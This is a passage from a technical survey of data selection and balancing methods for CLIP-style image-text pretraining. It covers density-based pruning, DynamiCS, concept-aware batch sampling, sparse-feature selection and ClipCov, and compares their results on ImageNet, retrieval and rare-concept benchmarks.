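With N pairs to keep, cluster j has a target of P_j N. The temperature τ is 0.1, so a difference of 0.1 in complexity changes the target by a factor of 2.7.

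Suppose three clusters have complexities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the curator wants 1,000 pairs. The method sets targets of 665, 245 and 90 pairs, regardless of the clusters' original sizes. If the first cluster has only 565 pairs, the method keeps them all and chooses the counts closest to the targets in squared error. This adds 50 pairs to each of the other two targets, giving 295 and 140. Within each cluster, the method keeps the images furthest from the centroid, on the view that the model learns less from typical images.

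Abbas and colleagues first deduplicated LAION-440M and then pruned it to several sizes, using 500 clusters of DINOv2 vectors. These are the results for ViT-B/32, with accuracy and recall in per cent:

| Corpus | Pairs, millions | Training cost, % | ImageNet | COCO retrieval | Average over 38 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | 400 | 100 | 62.9 | 43.9 | 52.7 |
| LAION-440M | 440 | 99 | 64.1 | 48.1 | 53.0 |
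| deduplicated | 277 | 69 | 64.3 | 48.9 | 53.1 |
| deduplicated and pruned | 222 | 55 | 65.2 | 48.4 | 53.1 |
| deduplicated and pruned | 166 | 42 | 65.5 | 48.4 | 51.6 |
| deduplicated and pruned | 112 | 28 | 64.1 | 45.7 | 49.8 |

The paper's main claim is that its smallest pruned corpus beats LAION-400M on ImageNet by 1.1 points with 28% of the training compute. LAION-440M already had the same lead before any pruning. It came from a larger pool, and earlier researchers had removed pairs with simple captions or with the caption printed in the image. Pruning preserved that lead with much less compute, and moderate pruning widened it by as much as 1.4 points.

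Heavy pruning lowered accuracy on other tests. Between LAION-440M and the smallest corpus, accuracy fell from 74.7% to 55.1% on car models and from 37.2% to 9.2% on handwritten digits, where guessing would give 10%. Shorter training explains part of the general decline. When Abbas and colleagues trained for about two-thirds longer on the 166 million pairs, retrieval improved by 0.8 points and ImageNet by 0.4.

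They also tested whether pushing the clusters towards equal sizes would help further, by guaranteeing each cluster a minimum number of pairs. The best result came without this constraint. At full scale, they compared density-based pruning with an older method that differs only in using a fixed balance between clusters. The older method scored 65.1% with 166 million pairs and 62.8% with 112 million, 0.4 and 1.3 points below density-based pruning.

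A likely reason is that equal sizes give a cluster of near-identical product photographs as many pairs as a varied one. But the experiment with the constraint used only 50 million pairs in 500 clusters, or about 100,000 pairs per cluster. A cluster that broad can contain both common and rare things, so making the clusters equal in size would not have made concepts equally frequent.

### Balancing before and after quality filtering

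Abbas and colleagues repeated the work on a raw DataComp pool of about 120 million pairs, where they could combine pruning with a match filter. The filter keeps the pairs whose image and caption an existing CLIP model scores as most similar. Every model in this table trained on 128 million samples.

| Steps | Pairs kept, millions | ImageNet accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|
| density-based pruning | 24 | 19.1 |
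| deduplication, density-based pruning | 24 | 20.2 |
| match filter | 38 | 27.3 |
| deduplication, match filter | 38 | 27.9 |
| deduplication, match filter, density-based pruning | 19 | 32.0 |

Density-based pruning raised the score by 4.1 points when the corpus had already passed the match filter. Without that filter, pruning produced a much weaker model than filtering alone. Pruning uses only the images, so it cannot detect wrong captions, and because it tends to keep unusual images, it may keep junk over good images in a raw pool. Removing duplicates first improved both methods by about a point at most.

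LAION's pairs had already been filtered by CLIP match score. Filtering the deduplicated corpus by match score again, from 277 to 222 million pairs, lowered ImageNet accuracy from 64.3% to 61.6%, whereas density-based pruning to the same size raised it to 65.2%. Once most of the badly matched pairs are gone, redundancy seems to be a better reason to remove a pair than a low match score.

### DynamiCS: shrinking large clusters and repeating small ones

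Pruning can reduce the head but cannot add examples to the tail. *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* introduces a method, DynamiCS, that does both. If cluster i has c_i pairs and each epoch (one round of sampling) should contain T pairs in total, the cluster supplies

$$S_i=\frac{c_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_j c_j^{\alpha}}\cdot T$$

The exponent α controls how evenly the sample is spread across clusters. At α = 1, every cluster keeps its original share, as in random sampling. At α = 0, every cluster supplies the same number of pairs. Values in between shrink the differences between clusters but keep their order by size.

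Raising cluster sizes of 1,000,000 and 1,000 pairs to the power α = 0.2 gives 15.8 and 4.0, so a ratio of 1,000 to 1 shrinks to about 4 to 1. An image in the small cluster therefore appears in training about 250 times as often as one in the large cluster. When S_i exceeds c_i, the method repeats pairs to make up the difference.

DynamiCS draws a new sample every epoch, so a pair left out of one epoch can appear in the next. MetaCLIP's usual threshold and density-based pruning instead discard pairs permanently. DynamiCS takes few pairs from large clusters in each epoch, but over a long run the model trains on many different pairs from them.

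The researchers tested each part by training ViT-B/16 models on DataComp pairs that a separate filtering network had already selected for quality. About 130 million of these pairs were still online. Each model processed 640 million samples at low resolution and 128 million at full resolution, and each epoch used half the corpus.

| Sampling method | ImageNet, % | Let It Wag!, % |
|---|---|---|
| random half, fixed | 64.5 | 35.5 |
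| random half, redrawn each epoch | 66.2 | 36.2 |
| cluster scaling, fixed | 68.0 | 43.7 |
| cluster scaling, redrawn each epoch (DynamiCS) | 69.2 | 46.5 |

Cluster scaling accounts for most of the improvement, especially on Let It Wag!, which tests rare concepts. Redrawing the sample added 0.7 points on that test with random sampling and 2.8 with cluster scaling. Cluster scaling leaves out most of each large cluster in any one epoch, which may be why redrawing helps it more.

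### How even is best?

DynamiCS then varied α in short runs of 106 million samples. The second column shows what an original ratio of 1,000 to 1 becomes at each α.

| α | Ratio after sampling | ImageNet, % | Let It Wag!, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 38.5 | 19.5 |
| 0.2 | 4 to 1 | 39.2 | 20.2 |
| 0.4 | 16 to 1 | 38.2 | 19.6 |
| 0.6 | 63 to 1 | 36.9 | 17.5 |
| 0.8 | 251 to 1 | 36.4 | 15.6 |
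| 1 | 1,000 to 1 | 33.8 | 13.4 |
| 2 | 1,000,000 to 1 | 19.4 | 5.1 |

Going from the corpus's own proportions to α = 0.2 raised ImageNet accuracy by 5.4 points and Let It Wag! accuracy from 13.4% to 20.2%. Exaggerating the imbalance with α = 2 severely reduced accuracy. Accuracy barely changed between α = 0 and α = 0.4, so flattening this corpus with any value in that range gives nearly all the benefit.

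The sweep has one run per setting, so its results alone do not show whether the 0.7-point gap between α = 0 and α = 0.2 is larger than chance variation between runs. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) trained two CLIP designs three times each, and average zero-shot accuracy had standard deviations of 0.27 and 0.40 points. *KALE* (2026), which adjusts an already trained CLIP model, reports a standard deviation of 0.41 points over seven nearly identical runs. If each run has a standard deviation of 0.4 points, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 0.57 points, so a gap of 0.7 could easily be chance.

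Those figures are averages over several tests, some of them erratic. Accuracy on ImageNet alone can be steadier, and Xu and colleagues saw it vary by only about 0.1 points. When the researchers started DynamiCS from 10,000, 25,000, 50,000 or 70,000 clusters, ImageNet accuracy stayed between 39.0% and 39.2%, while Let It Wag! accuracy moved between 19.0% and 20.2% with no clear trend. The advantage of α = 0.2 is therefore probably real on ImageNet, but on Let It Wag! it is smaller than the differences between those four runs.

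The best value of α might also depend on training length. With half the corpus per epoch and about 10,800 clusters, full flattening (α = 0) draws about 6,000 pairs from each cluster. Each image in a cluster of 1,000 would then appear about six times per epoch, which comes to ten times in the short sweep and nearly 240 times in the longest DynamiCS run, of 2.56 billion samples. That much repetition may teach the model little more about a concept, and any mislabelled pair would recur just as often. Full flattening could therefore fall further behind in such a long run, but the sweep did not test this.

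Vo and colleagues found a steadier benefit from evenness when they resampled ImageNet itself. Accuracy fell from 82.7% with equal class sizes (a power-law exponent of 0) to 79.0%, 74.2% and 57.0% with exponents of 0.5, 1 and 2. This setting favours full evenness because people had checked the classes and the test used the same ones. Web clusters are noisier and only loosely match the classes in a test.

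### How the clusters are drawn

DynamiCS also has to deal with k-means splitting common concepts. After forming 50,000 clusters, it merges those whose centroids have a cosine similarity above 0.7. This step matters more than the choice between α = 0 and α = 0.4:

| Merge above a similarity of | Clusters left | ImageNet, % |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 5,632 | 38.9 |
| 0.7 | 10,808 | 39.2 |
| 0.8 | 21,277 | 37.7 |
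| 0.9 | 39,300 | 35.6 |
| no merging | 50,000 | 34.9 |

Random sampling scored 33.8% in the same short runs. Cluster scaling gained 1.1 points over this without merging clusters and 5.4 points with merging. If websites occupy 300 of 10,000 clusters, a sampler that draws equally from every cluster still gives them 3% of the corpus. The starting number of clusters makes little difference, probably because merging removes most of the extra clusters.

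How much the choice of embedding model matters depends on the method. In *SemDeDup*, vectors from OpenAI's CLIP and from a CLIP trained on LAION led to almost the same ImageNet accuracy, 67.0% and 66.9%. Any good encoder can easily find near-copies. For density-based pruning, Abbas and colleagues tried five kinds of vector, from images, captions or both, and DINOv2's image vectors worked best. But they had tuned the other settings for DINOv2, which gave it an advantage.

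Vo and colleagues found a much larger effect. When they clustered with an encoder trained on their uncurated pool, a model trained on the selected images scored 39.6% on ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, while one trained on the whole pool scored 46.9%. With an encoder trained on ImageNet, the same procedure reached 66.4%. ImageNet is a balanced set that people assembled by hand, so the automatic method still depended on human curation. DynamiCS relies on DINOv2, whose training images came from a search for pictures resembling existing datasets, so DynamiCS's clusters may separate things that resemble those datasets more finely than others.

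### Rare concepts and the tests that lose

The DynamiCS paper also gives Let It Wag! scores for its longer runs and for other ViT-B/16 models.

| Model | Training pairs | Samples seen, billions | ImageNet, % | Let It Wag!, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP | private, 400 million | 12.8 | 68.3 | 37.9 |
| OpenCLIP | LAION-400M | 12.8 | 67.1 | 39.1 |
| LaCLIP | LAION-400M, rewritten captions | 12.8 | 69.4 | 48.4 |
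| MetaCLIP | balanced by word list, 400 million | 12.8 | 70.8 | 46.5 |
| RECLIP | LAION-400M, 298 million still online | 2.7 | 62.9 | 36.0 |
| DynamiCS | LAION-400M, 298 million still online | 2.7 | 67.5 | 45.5 |
| no resampling | filtered DataComp, 130 million | 1.4 | 68.7 | 42.4 |
| DynamiCS | filtered DataComp, 130 million | 1.4 | 71.3 | 50.2 |
| DynamiCS | filtered DataComp, 130 million | 2.7 | 72.6 | 52.0 |

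The best DynamiCS model used 299 GPU-hours, about 3% of the compute used to train OpenAI's CLIP or OpenCLIP. Much of that saving comes from low-resolution images. RECLIP also uses them, so comparing DynamiCS with RECLIP better isolates the effect of sampling. DynamiCS scored 4.6 points higher than RECLIP on ImageNet and 9.5 points higher on Let It Wag! On the filtered DataComp pairs, the gains were 2.6 and 7.8 points for the same number of samples. Rewriting captions can also help with rare concepts. LaCLIP, trained on the same corpus with captions rewritten by a language model, scored 9.3 points above OpenCLIP on Let It Wag! The DynamiCS paper does not compare its method with density-based pruning.

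Other tests had mixed results. In the runs with 640 million low-resolution samples, DynamiCS beat a fixed random half by 14.5 points on bird species, 2.9 on COCO retrieval, 2.2 on CIFAR-100 and 0.3 on CIFAR-10. It did worse than the random half by 9.0 points on car models and 12.1 on handwritten digits. MetaCLIP's word-list balancing also helped with birds and hurt with cars and digits. Both methods probably cut back car images because cars are common online, but telling 196 models apart takes many examples.

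Vo and colleagues traced a similar loss to particular clusters. Nine of the 50 largest clusters in their pool showed bedrooms, other interiors or buildings. Together these nine held 35 million images, or 5% of the pool. Balancing kept about 600,000 of those images, which made up 0.6% of the new corpus. The model trained on that corpus was slightly worse at outlining the objects in a scene and at estimating depth indoors.

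## Choosing pairs by the concepts they contain

Cluster-based balancing puts each image in a single group, although most photographs show several things. Three other methods select pairs by their content, using the objects a detector finds, the features a sparse autoencoder learns, or the way images and captions vary together. Each gave higher ImageNet accuracy than random selection, but the effect on retrieval depended on which pairs it selected. Classification benefits from a wide range of concepts, and retrieval from images with many objects. K-Center, an older method that only spreads the selected pairs across embedding space, did worse than random selection on ImageNet when it kept a tenth of the data.

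### Labelling the objects in 128 million pairs

In *Concept-Aware Batch Sampling Improves Language-Image Pretraining*, Ghosh, Udandarao and colleagues (2025) built DataConcept, a set of 128 million image-text pairs drawn at random from DataComp's unfiltered pool, with labels for the objects in each image. Their concept list started with the 4,029 concepts from the earlier frequency study and grew to 19,261 with class names from three object-recognition projects. They merged plurals, spelling variants and near-synonyms such as "tv" and "television", but kept related things such as hedgehogs and porcupines separate.

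The longer list made RAM++, the tagging network from the frequency study, less reliable. At the old threshold of 0.7, it tagged one picture with more than 30 kinds of snake. A threshold of 0.8 left many images with no tags, so Ghosh and colleagues settled on 0.75. They then passed the tags to GroundingDINO, a detector that has to draw a box around each object it reports. They ran it on every image at four resolutions and merged overlapping boxes with the same label.

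After this check, 12,253 concepts, or 64% of the list, appeared at least once. Some of the others may be present but undetected, because the box requirement tends to exclude very rare objects. The counts are uneven. "Man" has 21 million labels, the median concept has 489, and only 5,326 concepts have more than 1,000. Half of the images have three labels or fewer.

Ghosh and colleagues also used a vision-language model, Qwen2-VL, to write a new caption for each image from its original caption and its list of detected concepts. In a sample of a million pairs, the exact name of a detected concept appeared in the original caption 4% of the time and in the new one 51% of the time.

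### Batches with more concepts or more objects

Concept-Aware Batch Sampling (CABS) uses these labels to choose pairs during training, so the dataset doesn't have to be filtered in advance. At each step it draws 20,480 pairs at random, scores them and trains on 4,096 of them. The labels affect only this choice, and the loss stays the same. The two versions of CABS score pairs differently.

CABS-DM, short for diversity maximisation, aims for a wide and even range of concepts. It fills the batch one pair at a time, always taking the pair with the highest score:

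$$h(i)=\frac{1}{|C_i|}\sum_{c\in C_i}\left(\frac{t_c-n_c}{t_c}+\frac{1}{F_c}\right)$$

Here C_i is the set of concepts in pair i, n_c is the number of times concept c already appears in the batch, t_c is its target, and F_c is its count among the 20,480 candidates. No target exceeds 40. Once a concept reaches its target, the method rules out every remaining pair that contains it.

Suppose letter openers appear in five candidates and the batch has none yet, while men appear in 3,000 candidates and the batch already has 30 of the 40 allowed. A letter opener contributes 1 + 1/5 = 1.2, and a man contributes about 0.25. A photograph of a letter opener alone scores 1.2, but one of a man holding a letter opener scores the average of the two, 0.73. Once the batch has 40 men, the photograph with the man is no longer eligible. The rule therefore tends to favour images that show a rare thing alone over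 images that show it with common things.

In one comparison, a random batch contained 1,945 different concepts and a CABS-DM batch contained 3,234. CABS-DM keeps a fifth of the candidates, so rare concepts can appear at most five times as often as under random selection. It reduces the frequency of common concepts by a much larger factor. For example, at DataConcept's frequencies, "man" would appear hundreds of times in a random batch, far above CABS-DM's limit of 40.

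CABS-FM (frequency maximisation) takes the 4,096 candidates with the most labelled concepts. It has no per-concept targets, so a batch can repeat the same common objects many times.

Ghosh and colleagues compared both versions with random batches, using 128 million samples for every model. They also tested SigLIP, a variant of CLIP that classifies each image-caption combination separately as a match or a mismatch. The table gives ImageNet accuracy for CABS-DM and retrieval scores for CABS-FM, both as percentages.

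| Model and captions | ImageNet: random | ImageNet: CABS-DM | COCO: random | COCO: CABS-FM | Flickr30K: random | Flickr30K: CABS-FM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, original | 17.3 | 21.9 | 9.7 | 11.0 | 16.2 | 21.9 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, rewritten | 21.7 | 26.7 | 24.0 | 30.4 | 41.3 | 52.9 |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16, original | 17.2 | 24.1 | 11.1 | 12.3 | 18.9 | 23.9 |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16, rewritten | 28.8 | 34.7 | 37.1 | 39.7 | 57.0 | 63.5 |

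The full evaluation has 26 classification tests and two retrieval tests. With CLIP and the original captions, CABS-DM beat random batches on 23 of the classification tests. Its average classification accuracy was 30.7%, compared with 28.2% for random batches, and its accuracy on the rare concepts of Let It Wag! was 7.5%, compared with 5.1%. The supplement to *Concept-Aware Batch Sampling Improves Language-Image Pretraining* has results for three runs of each method. ImageNet accuracy varied by only a few hundredths of a point between runs, so the ImageNet gain of more than four points is not due to chance.

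For retrieval, rewriting the captions helped more than choosing pairs with CABS-FM. With random batches, rewritten captions raised CLIP's COCO score by 14.3 points, while CABS-FM with the original captions raised it by 1.3. Original captions rarely name the objects in an image, so a model can learn little from the extra objects that CABS-FM selects. With rewritten captions, the gain from CABS-FM grew to 6.4 points.

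Two other ways of choosing batches, GRIT-VLP and MAFA, helped much less. Both put similar pairs in the same batch, which makes the true caption harder to pick out. CLIP scored 17.6% on ImageNet with GRIT-VLP and 17.0% with MAFA, about the same as with random batches. With CABS-DM, it scored between about 21% and 22% whether the method discarded half of the candidates or nine-tenths, so at most doubling the usual exposure of rare concepts was enough to produce most of the gain.

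Both versions still helped after quality filtering. When Ghosh and colleagues kept only the 30% of pairs whose images and captions matched best, CABS-DM raised CLIP's ImageNet accuracy from 27.3% to 30.1%, and CABS-FM raised its COCO score from 13.8% to 15.9%. In these runs, both versions discarded half of the candidates at each step rather than four-fifths.

They also trained for ten times as long, on 1.28 billion samples. Before random batches began repeating pairs, training with them took 3.2 times as many steps to reach CABS-DM's ImageNet accuracy and twice as many to reach CABS-FM's retrieval score. CABS's advantage shrank later in training, when it may have repeated some pairs up to 50 times. These comparisons leave out the work of labelling the pool, although other models can reuse the labels.

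### Why classification and retrieval favour different pairs

Ghosh and colleagues ran their labelling method on 4,096 images from each of ImageNet and COCO. Most of the ImageNet images contained a single object, while the COCO images usually contained several.

ImageNet has many classes, so it helps to train a model on a wide range of concepts, preferably in images where it is clear which object the caption names. CABS-DM favours such images because a crowded scene is more likely to include a concept that has already reached its target, which makes the scene less likely to be selected.

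COCO retrieval depends on matching combinations of mostly common objects. A street scene with a cyclist, a dog and a parked van helps a model learn this if the caption mentions them, while a photograph of a lone letter opener does not. The fact that cyclists and dogs are already common in the corpus matters less here.

A test of fixed subsets supports this explanation. Ghosh and colleagues adapted MetaCLIP's balancing method to count detected objects instead of caption words. They kept 25.6 million pairs and trained on each pair five times.

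| Model | Selection | ImageNet, % | COCO, % | Flickr30K, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | random batches from the full pool | 17.3 | 9.7 | 16.2 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | fixed balanced subset | 18.2 | 8.7 | 11.6 |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | random batches from the full pool | 17.2 | 11.1 | 18.9 |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | fixed balanced subset | 20.3 | 8.1 | 12.3 |

Balancing improved ImageNet accuracy but lowered scores on both retrieval tests. Some of the retrieval loss may come from repeating a smaller set of pairs. Repetition could also explain why a stricter limit of 20,000 pairs per concept, which left only 14 million pairs, lowered CLIP's ImageNet accuracy to 15.1%. Balancing raised CLIP's ImageNet accuracy by 0.9 points, much less than in MetaCLIP's own experiments. The difference may be because MetaCLIP also removes vague captions, which counting objects in images does not do.

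The main experiments do not test CABS-DM on retrieval or CABS-FM on classification, so it is unclear how much choosing the wrong version would hurt performance. However, training for breadth does not seem to stop a model from representing complex scenes. Ghosh and colleagues connected their image encoders to a language model and trained the combination to answer questions about pictures. On GQA, a set of questions about everyday scenes, it scored 37.8% with the CABS-DM encoder and 22.7% with the encoder trained on random batches.

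### Diminishing returns for each feature

Zhang and colleagues score a subset by the sparse autoencoder features in its images instead of by detected objects. The autoencoder has 16,384 features, learned from patches of ImageNet images. The score is the sum of log(1 + support) over all features, where support is a feature's total activation strength in the chosen images.

Raising a feature's support from 1 to 2 adds log 3 − log 2 = 0.405 to the score, but raising it from 100 to 101 adds only log 102 − log 101 = 0.010. Support would have to rise from 100 to about 150 to add 0.405.

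The method builds its subset by repeatedly adding the image that raises the score most. The subset's score is always at least 63% of the best possible, though a high score does not guarantee an accurate model. Ranking all of CC12M took about 1.3 hours on one machine without GPUs.

To avoid isolated oddities, Zhang and colleagues also give an image credit for the features of similar images. They replace the strength of feature c in image i with

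$$\tilde{x}_i[c]=x_i[c]+\beta\sum_{t:\,i\in N(t)}a_{ti}\,x_t[c]$$

The sum covers every image t that has i among its three nearest neighbours, N(t). The weights a_ti depend on similarity and add up to 1 over the neighbours of t, and β sets how much the extra credit counts.

Suppose two images each have the same rare feature with a strength of 1. One is isolated, and the other is a near neighbour of two more images with that feature, each of which gives it a weight of 1/3. With β = 2, the isolated image keeps a strength of 1, while the other's strength rises to 1 + 2 × 2/3 = 2.33. If no chosen image has the feature yet, adding the isolated image raises the score by log 2 = 0.69, and adding the other raises it by log 3.33 = 1.20.

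In a test with ordinary classifiers on a tenth of Tiny-ImageNet, a small set of general images, adding the credit for neighbours with β = 2 raised accuracy from 12.0% to 23.5%. For a set of North American birds, a much smaller β of 0.05 worked best. In a broad collection, many of the rarest features may be accidents that teach a model little, whereas in a set of birds they more often distinguish one species from another.

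### Results on CC12M and the failure of K-Center

Zhang and colleagues trained a CLIP model with a ViT-B/16 encoder on each selected subset of CC12M. They compared their method with random selection, with keeping the pairs that an existing CLIP model scores as the best match, and with K-Center. K-Center repeatedly adds the image whose vector is furthest from those already chosen, so that no image in the corpus is far from a chosen one. The table gives zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet and recall at 1 on Flickr30K, both in per cent.

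| Share kept | Method | ImageNet | Flickr30K, finding captions | Flickr30K, finding images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | random | 3.6 | 3.8 | 3.1 |
| 10% | match score | 3.2 | 3.9 | 2.7 |
| 10% | K-Center | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 10% | sparse features | 6.4 | 3.7 | 2.6 |
| 50% | random | 20.9 | 31.1 | 22.4 |
| 50% | match score | 23.9 | 28.7 | 20.1 |
| 50% | K-Center | 21.5 | 38.4 | 26.7 |
| 50% | sparse features | 25.9 | 37.2 | 27.6 |
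| 100% | full corpus | 32.4 | 51.1 | 38.1 |

With a 10% subset, selection by sparse features nearly doubled ImageNet accuracy compared with random selection but did not improve retrieval. No method in the table reached 4% recall at that size, so these models had hardly learned retrieval. With a 20% subset, models trained on pairs selected by sparse features found the right caption for 15.4% of images, compared with 8.5% for random selection. The method uses only the images, so it does not check whether a caption describes the rare feature for which the pair was selected.

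At 50%, different selection methods again worked better for the two tasks. Selecting by match score raised ImageNet accuracy by 3.0 points over random selection but lowered both retrieval scores by more than 2 points. K-Center gained only 0.6 points on ImageNet but was the best method for finding captions.

K-Center fell below random choice at 10% probably because it selects outliers first. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 similar photographs of dogs and 20 outliers that resemble neither the dogs nor one another. If K-Center starts with a dog and selects ten images, the other nine will all be outliers. The ten images cover the embedding space well, but they include only one dog, and dogs were the only subject with enough examples for the model to learn. With a larger budget, K-Center runs out of outliers and takes more ordinary images, which may explain its recovery at 50%.

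Images that are far apart can also share many of the same features. In subsets containing a tenth of the bird images, Zhang and colleagues found that the effective number of features was 865 for random choice, 893 for K-Center and 1,124 for their sparse-feature method. K-Center therefore balanced the features only slightly better than random choice. Giving K-Center the sparse features instead of ordinary image vectors raised bird classification accuracy from 31.6% to 32.7%, still below the 35.6% for random choice. The sparse-feature method reached 42.9%, so most of its advantage over K-Center comes from how it scores a subset rather than from the features.

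In *Rethinking Representativeness and Diversity in Dynamic Data Selection*, Zhou, Hua and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about supervised classifiers. They point out that a subset can include the centre of every cluster and still miss common properties, such as colour or material, that do not correspond to the clusters.

The bird images also show that a rare feature can help even when it does not identify a class. Only 160 of the 23,929 training images strongly show a human hand. A random tenth kept 20 of them, covering 20 species, while the sparse-feature method kept 60, covering 50 species. Accuracy on test images with hands rose from 28.6% to 51.4%, probably because a model trained on images of hands with many species is less likely to associate a hand with any one of them. These were supervised classifiers, but web photographs also contain many incidental objects, so a CLIP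 model could benefit in the same way.

### Preserving how images and captions vary together

Joshi, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Efficient Contrastive Language-Image Pretraining*, use the captions as well as the images. They look for a subset that preserves the cross-covariance of the corpus, a matrix that records how each image feature varies with each caption feature:

$$C=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\mu_x)(y_i-\mu_y)^{\top}$$

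Here x_i and y_i are the image and caption of pair i, written as lists of numbers, and μ_x and μ_y are their averages over the n pairs.

Suppose an image feature is 1 when a picture has stripes and 0 otherwise, and a caption feature is 1 when the text contains "zebra" and 0 otherwise. In a corpus of four pairs, two have both features and two have neither. Each feature averages 0.5, as does their product, so the covariance is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Keeping one pair of each kind halves the data without changing the covariance. Keeping only the two zebra pairs reduces the covariance to 0 because neither feature varies, so a model could not learn from them that stripes and the word "zebra" go together.

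The theoretical argument uses a simplified model in which the encoders are matrices, F for images and G for captions. Its loss is

$$L=-\operatorname{Tr}(F\,C\,G^{\top})+\frac{\rho}{2}\lVert F^{\top}G\rVert^2$$

where the first term rewards agreement between true pairs and the second penalises large weights by an amount that ρ controls. The data enter this loss only through C. If a subset has nearly the same C as the full corpus, minimising the loss on either should give similar encoders, and therefore similar zero-shot accuracy.

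The argument assumes linear encoders and omits the exponentials in CLIP's loss, but real CLIP encoders are nonlinear. Joshi and colleagues also assume that each image and its caption express the same underlying features with little noise, which is often untrue of web captions, and that an existing CLIP model can recover those features. The guarantee is only that a subset will do about as well as the full corpus, so a faithful subset of an uneven corpus can have the same weakness on rare concepts.

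The practical method, ClipCov, goes beyond the theory. It uses OpenAI's CLIP to sort every pair into one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Within a class, it favours pairs whose image and caption match each other well, and whose image fits the other captions and caption fits the other images. It penalises choosing pairs that resemble each other. Further terms limit the influence of large classes, favour captions close to the class name and penalise pairs that resemble other classes. These additions make the subset more even and fit it to ImageNet's list of concepts.

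Joshi and colleagues trained CLIP models with a ResNet-50 image encoder for 30 passes over each subset. The table gives accuracy in per cent. They did not run random selection on CC12M.

| Subset | Test | Random | Match score | ClipCov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of CC3M | ImageNet | 4.0 | 6.5 | 11.3 |
| 10% of CC3M | average of 11 tests | 7.1 | 10.3 | 12.6 |
| 50% of CC3M | ImageNet | 13.5 | 18.5 | 19.1 |
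| 50% of CC3M | average of 11 tests | 16.6 | 20.8 | 21.3 |
| 10% of CC12M | ImageNet | – | 11.0 | 22.7 |
| 10% of CC12M | average of 11 tests | – | 14.7 | 16.9 |

They report that training on half of CC3M matched the accuracy of training on the full set. The advantage over selecting by match score is large for small subsets and nearly disappears when half the data is kept. It is also much larger on ImageNet than on other tests. On a tenth of CC12M, ClipCov gained 11.7 points on ImageNet and 2.2 on the average of 11 tests. This difference is expected because ClipCov sorts its data by ImageNet's class names.

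The theory accounts for about half of ClipCov's gain over the match score on ImageNet when training on a tenth of CC3M. Without the additional terms, the part that aims to preserve the cross-covariance scored 8.7% on ImageNet. It averaged 10.8% on the 11 tests, only 0.5 points above the match score. Of the additional terms, the one that favours captions close to class names added the most on ImageNet.

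ClipCov's success with small subsets also depends partly on what OpenAI's CLIP had learned from 400 million other pairs. When Joshi and colleagues replaced CLIP with a model trained only on CC3M, ImageNet accuracy fell to 6.7% for ClipCov and 5.0% for the match score.

The results of Joshi and colleagues and of Zhang and colleagues are not directly comparable, even on the same corpus. Both groups selected a tenth of CC12M by match score, but Joshi and colleagues' model scored 11.0% on ImageNet and Zhang and colleagues' scored 3.2%. Joshi and colleagues' schedule gives about 70,000 training steps with batches of 512, while Zhang and colleagues used 10,050 steps with batches of 16,384, repeating each pair roughly 130 times. The two groups also used different encoders. These differences changed the score by more than any choice of selection method did in Zhang and colleagues' own comparison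 of subsets of that size.

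## Training on chosen visual domains: photographs, sketches and unseen combinations

The methods in the previous section choose pairs by what an image shows, but images of the same thing also differ in style. A corpus may hold thousands of photographs of axes but no sketches of them. A domain is a group of images that share a style or source. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, trained CLIP models on datasets for which they chose the domains and the subjects within each domain. Models trained on photographs, paintings, clip art and other styles, but no sketches, were 30.1% accurate on sketches, compared with 19.5% for models trained on photographs alone. Adding sketches of other subjects did not improve accuracy further and sometimes lowered it. Web corpora also lack most combinations of subject and style, so ordinary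 CLIP models probably face the same problem.

### Where CLIP's robustness comes from

Ordinary ImageNet classifiers lose much of their accuracy when tested on sketches or unusual views of the same classes, while CLIP loses far less. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tests five possible causes of this difference: the number of training pairs, the choice of images, the use of captions in training, the prompts used in testing, and the contrastive loss.

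A more accurate model tends to do better on every test, so they compared models by effective robustness, which allows for this:

$$\rho=\text{acc}_{\text{new}}-\beta(\text{acc}_{\text{ImageNet}})$$

Here acc_new is a model's accuracy on the new test, and β gives the accuracy that models trained on ImageNet with the same ImageNet accuracy usually reach on that test. If models trained on ImageNet that score 70% on ImageNet usually score 15% on sketches, a model that scores 70% on ImageNet and 45% on sketches has an effective robustness of 30 percentage points.

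To separate the effects of captions and images, Fang and colleagues built ImageNet-Captions, which Wen and colleagues later used to study class imbalance. They took the web addresses in an old ImageNet release, kept the Flickr photographs that are also in the standard training set, and fetched each one's title, description and tags. This gave 463,622 images with both a class label and their original text, which names the class in 94% of cases. CLIP models trained on these pairs were about as robust as classifiers trained on the same images with labels, and both were far less robust than OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from OpenAI's text encoder raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

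In a second experiment, Fang and colleagues used different images and almost no language. They trained an encoder on YFCC15M's images without their captions, then taught it ImageNet's classes using the 1.7 million images whose text named exactly one class. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted tests, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on all the image-text pairs. They concluded that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from its more diverse training images. But YFCC15M differs from ImageNet in many ways, so a wide range of images might help in general, or web corpora might simply contain images like those in the tests.

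Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) found in *Quality Not Quantity* that a wider range of sources does not always help. They compared six sources, including Flickr, Wikipedia, Reddit and the stock-image site Shutterstock, with 5 to 15 million pairs from each. No source did best on every test. Shutterstock did best on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of black-and-white sketches of ImageNet's classes, and Reddit did best on ObjectNet, which shows objects from odd angles and against odd backgrounds.

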